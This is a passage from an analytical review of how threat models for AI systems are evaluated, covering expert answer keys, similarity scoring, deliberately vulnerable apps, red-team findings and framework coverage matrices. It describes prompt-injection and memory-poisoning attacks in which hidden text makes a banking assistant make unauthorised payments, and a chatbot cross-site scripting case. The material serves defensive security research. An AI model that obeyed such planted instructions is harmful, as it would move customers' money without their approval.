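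The four experts judged that four participants had found all the relevant threats. Two were data scientists, one had a degree in software systems, and one was a pharmacist who had struggled to identify the platform's components. The researchers were surprised that a layperson had found all the threats.

The pharmacist's success is less surprising given that ThreatFinderAI's database of 96 threats included all 44 on the experts' key. A user who drew the right components and accepted every suggestion could have had perfect recall without understanding any of the threats. If that user kept all 96 and only the 44 counted as correct, precision would be 46%. Von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that users still have to discard less relevant threats, but they don't count how many irrelevant ones the participants kept.

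The experiment shows that people without security training can operate the tool and retrieve what it contains, which may be very useful to a hospital with no AI security specialist. It doesn't show how much the tool helped, because no comparable group worked without it. It is also a weak test of the database, because the experts and the tool's developers drew on the same kinds of literature. An attack missing from that literature could be missing from both lists without affecting any participant's score. The experts who wrote the answer key also did the marking, and they may have been inclined to read their own threats into participants' wording.

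### Experts who do not write comparable models

Even a large bank whose specialists regularly produce threat models may lack a usable answer key. JPMorgan Chase had expert models for eight of its systems when its staff tested Auspex, a tool that turns an architecture diagram into a list of threats. Crossman, Plummer and colleagues (2025), in *Auspex*, report that they could not use those models as a key because the experts' practices were not standardised enough.

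This could easily happen at the bank in the running example. Specialists may divide threats more or less finely, and one might leave out threats that existing controls already deal with while another lists them together with the controls. Both models could be good, but a tool would score differently against each, partly because of the specialists' habits. If experts doing the same job at one company don't produce comparable lists, an answer key written by a single expert deserves some suspicion.

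Crossman and colleagues instead showed each expert the threats Auspex, running on GPT-4 Turbo, had generated for the system the expert already knew. The experts called 85 of the 246 threats false positives, meaning that they were impossible or not actual threats. The remaining 161 give a precision of about 65%, calculated without an answer key.

The experts also rated how realistic each threat was, and their two answers were sometimes inconsistent. They agreed that 16 of the 85 false positives were realistic, and they disagreed that 7 of the other 161 threats were. Only one expert judged each system, so the study doesn't show how often a second expert would have disagreed. An expert may also readily accept a fluently described threat that they would never have included in their own threat model.

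Crossman and colleagues did not ask the experts which threats Auspex had overlooked, so they could not measure recall. Even an unstandardised expert model could have supplied a few examples of missed threats. In the running example, a tool could list thirty sensible threats involving the bank's logins and databases and score 100% for precision while missing the leaflet.

Other studies used methods that make disagreement between experts harder to see. The four experts who wrote the medical platform's key worked as a group, so their list doesn't record what they disagreed about. The two markers in the study of the publishing system rarely disagreed, but they had already agreed on which leaves of the threat trees applied. Their results show that two people can apply an agreed key consistently, but not that they would have written the same key, which is harder.

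Researchers can avoid the difficulty by making up the list themselves. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, gave participants prewritten threats, half real and half bogus, and asked which were which. They tried the design on 41 master's students before a planned experiment with professionals. Some participants could consult a data flow diagram, GPT-3.5 Turbo, or both. Because the researchers know which threats are real, they can also count true negatives, the bogus threats that a participant correctly rejects. Ordinary threat modelling doesn't allow this count because nobody writes down all the non-threats they considered.

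This tests people's ability to judge threats but not to find them. Their judgments also depend on their assumptions. In one threat, an outsider without privileges submits malicious code to a project on the software-sharing site GitHub. Mbaka and Tuma class it as bogus because GitHub lets a project's owner turn on rules that block such changes. A participant who assumed the owner had not turned them on could reasonably call the threat real.

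### Matching by text similarity

Two experts can mark 260 student threats, but a language model can produce thousands in an afternoon, so researchers have increasingly used software to match threats to the experts' answers.

The common method uses an embedding model, which converts a piece of text into a long list of numbers. Training arranges these lists so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software then treats each list as an arrow and calculates the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

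cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the arrows' lengths. For example, the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Two arrows that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. The researcher picks a threshold and counts any pair that scores above it as a match.

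Similar wording can hide an important difference, as in these two invented threats to the bank:

- An attacker changes the account number in a payment request before the customer confirms it.
- An attacker changes the account number in a payment request after the customer confirms it.

The sentences share 13 of their 15 distinct words, and an embedding model would probably rate them as nearly identical, but the two threats need different defences. To deal with a change before confirmation, the bank has to show the customer the true payee, taken from the request itself and not from the assistant's description of it. This does not help with a change after confirmation, because the customer has already looked. To deal with that, the payment tool must check that the request it carries out is the one the customer approved. A threat model that includes only one of these threats could get credit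 for both.

Two descriptions of the same attack can also be wrongly scored as different. For example, "The insurer's leaflet tells the assistant to pay a stranger" and "indirect prompt injection through retrieved content causes an unauthorised transaction" describe the same attack but share no words. Embedding models are designed partly to catch such pairs, but researchers have to check whether a particular model does.

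Grofsky (2025) used this method to evaluate AegisShield, a tool that uses an OpenAI model to write STRIDE threats. The answer key was 243 threats that experts had described in 15 case studies. AegisShield analysed each case 30 times and generated 18 threats per run, 8,100 in total. Software compared each generated threat with the expert threats in the same STRIDE category, for 21,870 comparisons.

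The average similarity was 0.51, and about 7% of comparisons (1,594) reached the threshold of 0.7. Grofsky still concluded that the tool's output resembled the experts' work, because 14 of the 15 case studies met the study's definition of success. A run passed if at least one comparison reached 0.7, and a case study passed if significantly more than half of its 30 runs did.

Requiring only one match makes the test easy to pass. A run could pass with one good threat and 17 irrelevant ones. It could also pass by luck, since a run involved about 49 comparisons on average. If one in fifty pairs of unrelated threats reached 0.7 by accident, and the pairs were independent, the chance of at least one accidental match in a run would be 1 − 0.98⁴⁹, or about 63%. Scoring the threats generated for one case study against the experts' threats for a different one would be a good check. If those runs passed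 nearly as often, the test would be detecting general security vocabulary.

The results also depend on the threshold and the embedding model. Grofsky cites a usual threshold range of 0.5 to 0.7 and chose the strict end, 0.7. At 0.5, more than half of all the comparisons would have counted as matches. One embedding model that Grofsky tried missed several obvious matches, and another gave high scores to threats that had little in common. The study used a third because Grofsky found its scores the most reliable for these threats, although its developers had deprecated it for sometimes producing poor embeddings. The automatic marking therefore still depended on a human judgement about which pairs ought to match.

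Comparing threats only within the same STRIDE category reduces accidental matches, but it can miss real ones because the categories overlap. If an expert classified the leaflet attack as elevation of privilege and AegisShield classified it as tampering, the software would never compare the two entries.

Another concern with answer keys taken from published case studies is that a language model may have seen them, or close variants, in training. *ACSE-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for threat modelling of cloud systems, warns that many security tests risk confusing memorisation with understanding. It is hard to rule out that a model scored well by recalling the answers.

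### Several baselines and language-model judges

Mollaeefar and colleagues used text matching more cautiously, with four human baselines instead of one. Six tools based on language models generated the 56 threat models, which covered two applications involving biometric authentication. The generated threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall, and worst on expert-level threats.

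Comparing tools with novices' and experts' answers separately is more informative than a single score from one mixed key, which could hide that a tool matches the novices but misses what the experts added. Such a tool may be repeating the obvious. It may also have found the experts' threats, but the experts described them in such specific language that the matching software failed to recognise the equivalents. Someone would have to read a sample of the unmatched pairs to tell which happened.

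The differences between the tools came as much from how each one instructed its language model as from the model's reasoning ability. A low score can therefore reflect a tool's instructions as well as its model.

A language model can also do the scoring. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automated Threat Modeling*, Batista (2025) wrote an answer key by hand for SUNDIAL, an application belonging to a Portuguese engineering institute. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 then analysed the application with four sets of instructions. Batista compared the threats they listed with the key using three text measures and a language-model judge. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases, and BERTScore compares embeddings word by word.

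The judge scored the generated threats from 1 to 5 on separate points, including whether they covered the same targets, weaknesses and methods of attack as the key. Scoring weaknesses separately could help a judge distinguish the two payment threats above, since one involves a misleading confirmation screen and the other a missing check afterwards. A single similarity score would obscure the difference.

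No combination of model and instructions came close to the key in all six STRIDE categories. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the oldest of the three models, gave less detailed answers than the newer two. Batista used one application and one handmade key, so the ranking might change on another system. The age of the results also matters because newer models did better than older ones. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.5 are now old, and the AegisShield and six-tool results date from 2025 as well, so none of these results shows how a model from late 2026 would do.

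A language-model judge also needs testing. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) reports such a test for a related task, analysts' research on attackers and their campaigns. The judge received a reference article, a candidate answer and marking criteria that senior security experts had helped to draft, and it had to justify each decision. Human experts reviewed its judgements and largely agreed with them. That is encouraging, but summarising a known attack differs from deciding whether two possible attacks on a system are the same. Experts would also have to agree with the judge on pairs like the two payment threats before anyone relied on it to score threat models.

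Even a perfect matcher would measure only how closely a generated threat resembles what the experts wrote. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti, in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, suggest that a good description should pinpoint the design flaw and propose a defence, argue why the threat matters, and fit the specific system. A generated threat could meet these criteria better than the experts' answer but score lower because of the extra detail, while a vague threat could match a vague answer perfectly.

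### Agreement between language models

Researchers have no answer key for some kinds of threat. In *PriMod4AI*, Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues (2026) found no benchmark or expert list that covered both the ordinary privacy threats in LINDDUN and privacy attacks on AI models, such as working out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. So they gave the same task to two language models, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.1 405B, and measured how far the answers agreed.

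The models analysed a face authentication system with seven data flows and a self-driving system with fourteen. For each flow, software retrieved the seven most relevant passages from two collections, one on LINDDUN and one on attacks on AI models, and added them to the instructions. The researchers grouped similar threat names and compared the two models' judgements of whether each group was present. The models agreed on 78% of the judgements for face authentication and 72% for driving.

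Those percentages count cases in which neither model reported a threat as agreement. If two models each make 100 yes-or-no judgements about the bank's assistant, and each reports 15 threats, only four of which are the same, they agree on those four threats and on the 74 cases in which neither reported one. Their agreement is therefore 78%, but they share only four of the 26 threats that at least one of them reported.

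Statisticians try to allow for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each model's answer is yes. In the bank example, P_e is 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745, so kappa is only about 0.14. Savaliya and colleagues report kappas of 0.75 and 0.69, but these are inconsistent with their agreement figures. If two models agree on 78% of a set of yes-or-no judgements, their kappa on that set cannot be above about 0.58, and at 72% the limit is about 0.47. The raw percentages are safer to use, as long as the blanks are taken into account.

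The study also grouped names loosely. Its software merged two names if the words they shared made up more than a fifth of the distinct words across the two names. "Model extraction attack" and "training data extraction attack" share two of five distinct words, so they would count as one threat, even though an attacker copies the model in the first and recovers people's records from it in the second. If one language model had reported the first attack and another had reported the second, the study could have recorded agreement where there was none.

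A more basic problem is that the two models' answers were not independent. Both models worked from the same diagrams, instructions and retrieved passages, and their training data probably overlapped. An error in a passage could cause the same mistake in both answers, and an attack missing from the collections could easily be missing from both. The agreement is better evidence that the method gives similar results when one model is swapped for another than that the models' reasoning was largely free of invention, which is what Savaliya and colleagues take it to suggest.

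When two models give opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 22% of the judgements, their error rates must average at least 11%. On the other 78%, they could both be right or both be wrong. The bank could sensibly send its experts the disputed threats first, but these would not include the leaflet attack if neither model had thought of it.

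## Testing threat models on systems with known vulnerabilities

Security trainers build deliberately flawed applications that students can attack legally, and they usually publish a list of the flaws. Adamov and colleagues used two of these lists as answer keys for threat models. Anyone who doubts an entry can check it in the code, which isn't possible with a specialist's list of threats.

### The method

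The researchers drew an architecture diagram and a data flow diagram of each application and gave them to two threat-modelling tools. Neither tool received the list of flaws. Once the tools had produced their threats, an expert went through the known vulnerabilities. A vulnerability counted as covered if at least one threat described it, or described the condition that lets an attacker exploit it. The score is:

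Vulnerability coverage = V_covered / V_known

V_known is the number of vulnerabilities on the list, and V_covered is the number of those that the expert marked as covered. This is like recall, but it counts vulnerabilities instead of threats, and a single threat can cover several vulnerabilities.

A tool that is given only a system's design has to infer likely flaws, whereas a code scanner can look for them in the code. One of the applications, for example, stores passwords in plain text, which a data flow diagram doesn't show. The tool covers this flaw by suggesting that someone might steal readable passwords from the database, but it could suggest the same for a bank that had protected its passwords properly. Coverage therefore measures how well the threats a tool suggests for this kind of system match the flaws the trainers built in. This is a reasonable test of a threat model, since engineers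 often write one before any code exists.

One tool was ThreMoLIA, which the researchers develop themselves. It runs on GPT-5 and draws on seven frameworks, including STRIDE, LINDDUN, ATLAS and OWASP's list for language-model applications. The other was the Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool, which applies a fixed, STRIDE-based library of threats to the diagram.

### Results on two applications

AzureGoat is a web application with badly configured services in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and its answer key listed seven vulnerabilities. ThreMoLIA covered all seven. Microsoft's tool covered four, missing cross-site scripting (an attacker's code runs in another user's web page), insecure direct object reference (a user opens someone else's record by changing an identifier) and server-side request forgery (an attacker makes the server send requests on their behalf).

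VulnBank is a practice banking application with an AI customer-support agent, so it resembles the bank in the running example. Its key listed 63 vulnerabilities. Working from the diagram alone, ThreMoLIA covered 46, or 73%. With extra project documentation it covered 54, and with even more documentation it covered 52. Merging the outputs from those two configurations gave 58, or 92%. Microsoft's tool covered 35, or 56%.

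The researchers merged two outputs, of 54 and 52 vulnerabilities, into a list of 58, so the two had 48 in common. The output produced with the fuller documentation therefore added four vulnerabilities and omitted six. Some of this difference may be ordinary variation between runs of a language model.

### AI flaws and ordinary flaws

Ten of VulnBank's 63 vulnerabilities concern the AI support agent. Microsoft's tool missed all ten, while ThreMoLIA's best configurations covered all ten.

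| Tool | AI flaws | Other flaws | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThreMoLIA, two outputs merged | 10 of 10 (100%) | 48 of 53 (91%) | 58 of 63 (92%) |
| Microsoft's tool | 0 of 10 (0%) | 35 of 53 (66%) | 35 of 63 (56%) |

Microsoft's tool did fairly well in one domain and found nothing in the other, but its overall score of 56% could be mistaken for moderate coverage of both. The overall score also depends on how many AI flaws the trainers happened to include. *Vulnerable Bank Application* (Commando-X, 2025) listed 53 vulnerabilities in March 2025 and had no AI group. If the tool covered the same 35, it would score 66% against that list. If the trainers had added 30 AI flaws instead of ten, the score would have been 42%. For a cross-domain framework, it makes more sense to report each domain separately.

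The merged result covered 23 more vulnerabilities than Microsoft's tool, of which ten were AI flaws and 13 were ordinary flaws. On the diagram alone, the difference in ordinary flaws may have been much smaller. If the 46 vulnerabilities that ThreMoLIA covered included all ten AI flaws, it covered 36 ordinary ones, only one more than Microsoft's tool.

STRIDE relies on an analyst to think of the attacks. Microsoft's tool worked without one, and its library evidently didn't contain those attacks, so its result of zero doesn't show that STRIDE is useless for AI.

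The experiment also doesn't show that ATLAS or the OWASP lists produced ThreMoLIA's ten out of ten, because ThreMoLIA differs from the other tool in using GPT-5 as well as in its catalogues. GPT-5 may have covered the AI flaws from general knowledge. In an early trial, Jedrzejewski and colleagues described a simple application to GPT-3.5 Turbo without giving it any catalogue, and its output still mentioned the OWASP list and ATLAS. Running GPT-5 on the same diagram with no catalogue, then with STRIDE alone, then with all seven frameworks would help to separate the effect of the catalogues from that of the model's general knowledge.

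VulnBank also tests only part of what a cross-domain framework is meant to cover. For example, none of the eight groups on Commando-X's list deals with mistakes by the bank's staff.

### How much weight the scores can bear

Seven out of seven is a perfect score on a very short test. Suppose a tool has the same chance p of covering each vulnerability, independently of the others. It then covers all seven with probability p⁷. The usual 95% interval takes as its lower limit the value of p at which that probability is 2.5%:

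p = 0.025^(1/7) ≈ 0.59

A tool that covers only 59% of such vulnerabilities could therefore have produced this result with some luck. By the same calculation, the lower limit for ten out of ten is 69%, and the interval for Microsoft's four out of seven is 18% to 90%.

Both tools were tested on the same seven vulnerabilities, so it is more informative to compare their results on each one. They differed on three, and ThreMoLIA did better on all three. If a coin toss had decided each of those three, the same tool would have done better on all of them a quarter of the time.

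These calculations also assume that the vulnerabilities are a random sample of the ones the tool will meet in practice. But trainers choose flaws that are well known and easy to teach, so real coverage could be below 59%.

VulnBank's 63 entries give narrower intervals, but they aren't 63 separate tests. Commando-X's list includes "no session expiration" under two headings and has separate entries for path traversal and directory traversal, which are two names for the same flaw. SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query, appears three times, so one general threat about it could score three points. Another entry is just "information disclosure", the name of a STRIDE category.

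The marking may also have affected the results. Microsoft's tool missed cross-site scripting and insecure direct object reference on AzureGoat, but it got full marks for client-side flaws on VulnBank. Commando-X apparently lists both flaws in that group. The tool applies a fixed library, so the difference probably came from how the researchers drew the diagrams or how the expert judged the matches. The researchers were also testing their own tool, which makes loose matching a greater concern. It would help to add a second marker and to keep markers from knowing which tool produced each threat.

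Merging outputs can raise coverage but never lower it, because the score has no penalty for extra threats. Adamov and colleagues acknowledge that the merged result does not cost the same as one run of Microsoft's tool. They also ran each ThreMoLIA configuration three times and aggregated the results. If that meant pooling every threat, the 58 came from six runs. Someone at the bank would have to read all that output, so the comparison should include reading time.

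GPT-5's training data may also have included the applications. INE Labs' *AzureGoat* (2022) had been public for three years when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and VulnBank for six months. The researchers changed the applications' names before showing the diagrams to the model, but it might still recognise an unusual combination of features. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a study of tools that look for flaws in code, deals with this by using only vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training data ends. For threat modelling, researchers could build a new vulnerable application and keep it private until they had tested the tools.

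### Threats that match nothing on the list

Suppose a tool reports 40 threats to the bank's assistant and ten match known vulnerabilities. Its precision is 25% if the other 30 count as errors and 100% if they all count as valid, which is how Adamov and colleagues treat threats that fit the chosen framework. Without further checking, the true figure could be anywhere between the two.

The code-auditing study counts every unmatched finding as a false alarm and presents the result as a worst case. That is a fair estimate of the most reading a tool could waste, but it would be a poor test of whether the findings are true. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested AI agents that review code at Airbnb. In one case, the known vulnerability exposed private messages through one part of a service. The agent missed it but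 reported eight findings about missing permission checks in five related parts. The study scored the case as a miss, although all eight findings could have been genuine.

An unmatched threat can also be valid if it describes an attack that VulnBank's code already blocks. A threat model should still include such a threat, because the next version of the code might not block the attack. To estimate precision, the bank could have reviewers sort a random sample of the 30 unmatched threats into undiscovered flaws, threats that existing defences block, and mistakes.

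An answer key can also list attacks that don't succeed. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) fixed the expected result of each attack on its test applications before running a scanner against them. The scanner raised no false alarms but missed three of the twelve exposures on the key, for a recall of 75%. The attack had failed in those three cases, so the scanner was right not to report them. Planting a flaw doesn't guarantee that an attack on it will work, particularly when the attack depends on how a language model responds.

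### Harm from combinations of components

Most entries on VulnBank's list describe one mistake in one place, such as a missing limit on file size. Trainers have good reason to prefer these because students can find them and instructors can explain them. The leaflet attack on the bank's assistant is harder to list this way because each component involved works as intended.

*Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes how testers at Positive Security found that their own bank's new chatbot was vulnerable to cross-site scripting. An attacker could put hostile text in the reference field of a payment to a customer, who could then lose control of the banking session by asking the chatbot to list the month's transactions. The bank fixed the problem quickly. The attack needed a payment system that accepts text from strangers, a model that repeats it, and a web page that uses the model's output without checking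 it.

VulnBank contains both cross-site scripting and prompt injection flaws, according to SourcePulse's project summary, *vuln-bank*. A tool could get full marks for identifying both flaws without showing that one can lead to the other.

Keys based on real vulnerabilities can also leave out combinations. For one of their two tests, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri needed to know which code change had introduced each vulnerability. They made their key more reliable by dropping cases that took several changes, such as when one change adds vulnerable code but leaves it switched off and a later one switches it on.

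A key could instead include whole attack paths. DEF CON's programme entry for the application's launch, *AzureGoat* (2022), advertises "multiple attack paths", which a key listing only seven flaws wouldn't score. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) shows how to write such paths down. Its software uses facts about a system and rules about attacks to work out what an attacker could reach. For the bank, a rule might be that an outsider can request a payment if they can write to a document the model reads and the model can call the payment tool. The software chains rules like this into a graph.

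Gandhi and colleagues produced graphs of multi-step attacks they had carried out on a trip planner and an automatic email responder, each made of several AI agents. They wrote the rules themselves, so the graphs don't show that the method would find an unexpected path. The graph format would still help with scoring threat models. The leaflet attack would be one item on the answer key, and a threat model would get credit only if it connected the document to the payment, not if it listed "untrusted documents" and "excessive payment rights" as separate threats.

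### Other test beds with AI components

Several newer test beds expose more of the AI system to testing. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *FinBot CTF Is Live* (2026) describes a deliberately vulnerable financial application that simulates several AI agents working together. The application is meant to accompany OWASP's top-ten list for agents, so it is a weak test of whether that list is complete. OpenA2A's *damn-vulnerable-ai-agent* provides vulnerable agents in 12 categories, and one of its stated purposes is to validate security tools.

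*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) simulates realistic environments and uses an automated attacker to test agents in them. It found that current agents were susceptible to attacks composed of several parts. *SoK* reports that testing whole scenarios often reveals faults in how components fit together, which tests of single components miss. These platforms measure whether attacks succeed, so using one to score threat models would require turning the successful attacks into an answer key and giving the threat modellers only the system's design.

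Test systems can also be unrealistic. FinBot is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which players solve staged challenges. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025), a review of 19 papers, warns that such challenges may not represent real penetration testing. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) uses five web applications meant to resemble ordinary software more closely, with 118 known vulnerabilities hidden in normal-looking business code. These applications would be a harder test than VulnBank for conventional flaws.

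### Red-team findings as an answer key

A bank with a working AI assistant can have a red team attack it and use the findings as an answer key for the threat model. The threat modellers finish first, the red team attacks without seeing their work, and reviewers then check how many of the red team's findings the threat model covered. The findings come from the bank's own system and can include combinations of vulnerabilities that nobody planted, as well as weaknesses in the assistant's behaviour. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) points out that some weaknesses, such as a tendency to follow instructions hidden in a document, emerge only when the agent is running.

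Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri built their key in much this way, from reports by outside researchers, paid penetration tests and the company's own engineers, including its red team. For one version of the test, a language model confirmed that 49 of the vulnerabilities were detectable just before the engineers' fix and no longer detectable just after it. The best of three AI reviewers found 71% of these, and the next best 61%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A single red-team exercise usually gives a bank far fewer cases. If it produced eight findings and the threat model covered six, coverage would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 97%.

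Before the exercise, the bank also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileCybench*, wrote 495 automatic checks for 13 Android applications, each testing whether a security property still held after an attack. Home Assistant, for instance, can unlock a front door when the owner's phone arrives home, so only the Home Assistant app should be able to report the phone's location. One AI agent found that any app on the phone could send a false location, and the check detected this even though nobody had reported the flaw before. In all, the project found 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities, and the applications' maintainers have confirmed 12 so far.

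At the bank, a check like this could compare every payment with the payee and amount the customer approved. It would catch the leaflet attack, the false note in the assistant's memory, and attacks nobody has imagined, as long as they end in an unapproved payment. Checks for general problems such as crashes are a poor substitute. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, they never caught anything in the runs that used them, and all 124 successful runs broke a property specific to the application. Somebody still has to think of the properties, though a list of outcomes the bank can't accept is probably shorter than a list of ways to cause them.

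Counting successful attacks would exaggerate the number of vulnerabilities in the key, since attackers tend to find the same ones. Three vulnerabilities accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs. The findings also depend on what the attackers can see. Agents with access to the source code found seven vulnerabilities that agents without it missed, but they missed two that the others found.

Red teams also need to repeat attacks that fail. If a hidden instruction works one time in twenty, a team that tries it twenty times has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of never seeing it work. The team would need 59 independent attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. *AgentLens* (2026), which searched five AI agents for vulnerabilities, acknowledges that it can't establish how many remain undiscovered. A red team at the bank also can't establish how many vulnerabilities it has missed.

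Red-team findings also go out of date. OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness*, a project for repeating security tests on agents, warns that small changes to a prompt, a model's settings or a tool's permissions can bring back old failures without anyone noticing. If the bank has replaced its language model since the exercise, it should repeat the attacks before using the old findings to score a new threat model.

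## Comparing frameworks with a common list and with each other

The tests so far score the threat models that teams or tools produce. Researchers can also compare frameworks directly, without modelling any particular system. They draw up one list of threats, read each framework's documents, and score how well each framework deals with each threat. The scores form a coverage matrix, with threats in the rows and frameworks in the columns.

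Here is a small comparison for the bank, with two invented frameworks. A score of 1 means little or no guidance, 2 means moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 means direct and specific guidance.

| Threat | Framework A | Framework B |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in a leaflet triggers a payment | 3 | 2 |
| A false note in the memory approves a new payee | 3 | 2 |
| The retrieval service fetches the wrong customer's records | 1 | 2 |
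| A customer denies having authorised a payment | 1 | 2 |

Both frameworks average 2. B covers all four threats if a 2 counts as coverage and none if only a 3 counts, while A covers half either way. The choice of rows matters just as much. Adding three more attacks on language models that A addresses and B omits would put A ahead even if a 2 counts as coverage, with five of seven threats covered to B's four.

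A matrix like this shows what a framework contains, which may differ from what people find when they use it. For example, the students in Scandariato and colleagues' study missed most of the threats in the trees they had available.

### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

In March 2026, Tam Nguyen, Moses Ndebugre and Dheeraj Arremsetty published a large matrix of this kind in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, a response to a request for information from NIST. They scored 16 frameworks on 193 threats to systems of several AI agents, producing 3,088 scores. A score of 1 meant minimal guidance, 2 meant moderate, indirect coverage, and 3 meant a direct and specific mitigation. They counted a threat as covered if the framework scored 2 or 3.

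OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, the project behind its top-ten list for agents, came first with 65.3%. ATFAA-SHIELD and a toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) tied for second. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Framework | Scored 2 or 3 | Scored 3 |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | 126 (65.3%) | 28 (14.5%) |
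| CDAO toolkit | 120 (62.2%) | 9 (4.7%) |
| ATFAA-SHIELD | 120 (62.2%) | 6 (3.1%) |
| MITRE ATLAS | 102 (52.8%) | 19 (9.8%) |

Most of this coverage is moderate. If only direct mitigations count, OWASP still leads, but its coverage falls to 14.5%, and ATLAS moves from fourth to second.

A framework can score 2 on a threat while offering little practical guidance on it. In 2021 the US Government Accountability Office published an accountability framework for people who audit federal agencies' use of AI. It scored 2 on 79 of the threats and 3 on none, so its coverage is 40.9%, even though Nguyen and colleagues write that it contains no specific technical controls. For example, one of its practices calls for human supervision, and they treat this as grounds for demanding approval procedures that don't exhaust the approvers. That reading may be fair, but the practice would give little help to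 an engineer trying to stop the leaflet attack.

### Where the list came from

Nguyen and colleagues started with an 86-chapter technical description of agent systems. They used a generative AI model to analyze each component from an attacker's perspective, which produced about 1,700 candidate threats. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI first reviewed the threats, and the team revised or dropped those the reviewer found redundant, mistaken or out of scope. Reviewing 1,700 threats at five minutes each would take one person about 142 hours.

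The matrix has 193 rows, each a heading with individual threats grouped beneath it. Some of these groups are very large. One has at least 111 numbered threats, including poisoned alerts that set off an agent's tools, tampered training data, and manipulation of how software shares out work between machines, but each framework gets a single score for all of them. All 16 frameworks scored 1 on five of the headings. One of the five is "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", which is probably too unspecific for any framework to have addressed directly.

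Each heading counts equally, so a category's weight depends on how many headings it is split into. Injection has seven, while non-determinism (systems behaving differently on different runs) has 34. A framework that dealt perfectly with injection and nothing else would have only 3.6% coverage, even though hidden instructions are probably the bank's most urgent AI problem.

The selection of threats also put some frameworks at a disadvantage. The prompts required the AI model to explain how each threat differed from known risks to single AI models, so that the list would not repeat what NIST had already published. NIST's risk management framework, which the team assessed together with AI 100-2, came sixth with 48.7%. The list is a poor test of NIST's work because it was designed to leave out much of what NIST covers. It is also an odd basis for the bank to choose a framework, since the bank's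 assistant has only one model and the list is weighted towards threats that need several agents.

The columns are uneven too. OWASP's entry combines five documents, while others consist of one.

The account of the scoring doesn't identify the scorers or report whether a second person would have given the same scores. This matters most in choosing between a 1 and a 2, which depends on whether the scorer considers indirect advice enough. If a stricter scorer had lowered one in five of OWASP's moderate scores, its coverage would have fallen to about 55% and, with the other scores unchanged, it would have ranked third.

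A different list can make the same organisation's work look much less complete. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) compares OWASP's guide with a set of proposed additions and marks some of them "Not Covered". In one of these, an agent becomes confused because it is working from text written by several other agents with different roles. The list was bound to expose gaps because it consists of threats proposed for addition to the guide. Both comparisons can be right, because OWASP's material may cover more than its rivals' and still lack these threats.

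### Checking the abstract against the tables

The abstract of *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* states that no framework "achieves majority coverage of any single category", but the paper's figures contradict this. OWASP's overall coverage is 65.3%, a weighted average of its coverage in the nine categories, so its coverage must be 65.3% or higher in at least one of them.

The table of category averages leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a framework covers a share f of the threats in a category. Its average score is highest if every covered threat scores 3 and every other threat scores 1:

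Highest possible average = 3f + 1 × (1 − f) = 1 + 2f

The average can therefore exceed 2 only if f is more than half. OWASP averages 2.16 on identity and provenance, 2.14 on injection and 2.12 on memory poisoning, so it must cover most of the threats in each of those categories. The same is true of ATLAS for trust exploitation, where it averages 2.09, and workflow architecture, where it averages 2.06.

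The abstract may be a garbled version of a claim under one of the charts that no category gets meaningful coverage from most *frameworks*. Nguyen and colleagues tested this claim by checking whether any category's average score across all 16 frameworks reached 1.6. Memory poisoning came closest, at 1.578. But a category can average less than 1.6 even when most frameworks cover it. For example, if nine frameworks scored 2 and seven scored 1, the average would be 1.5625.

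### Testing one framework's catalogue with another method

Researchers can also apply two frameworks to the same system and compare the resulting lists of threats. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, did this for AP2, a Google protocol that lets AI shopping agents pay on a customer's behalf. AP2 uses signed "mandates" to record what the customer authorised. The signatures don't protect the product descriptions, messages and tool results that an agent reads before drawing up a mandate, so a dishonest merchant can try to influence what the customer signs. The leaflet attack on the bank works similarly.

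The researchers used MAESTRO to build a catalogue of 48 threats across five ways of deploying AP2. They carried out attacks on their own test system covering the eight threats they rated most severe. Those eight have been shown to work, at least on that system, while most of the other 40 are based on analysis.

The catalogue was tested by running STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to write STRIDE threats, once on each deployment. Its input described AP2's roles, stages and security properties, but included none of the catalogue's titles or examples and nothing about MAESTRO. Running on GPT-5.3, the tool produced 124 threats.

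Another language model, GPT-5.5, then compared each catalogue entry with all 124 generated threats. A full match had to cover the affected component, the attack, its effect and any relevant deployment conditions, though several generated threats could cover these together. A partial match had the core failure and its effect but lacked some detail specific to AP2. After a manual check, 19 entries had full matches, 13 had partial matches and 16 had none. STRIDE-GPT therefore recovered 32 of the 48 threats (67%), or 40% counting only full matches.

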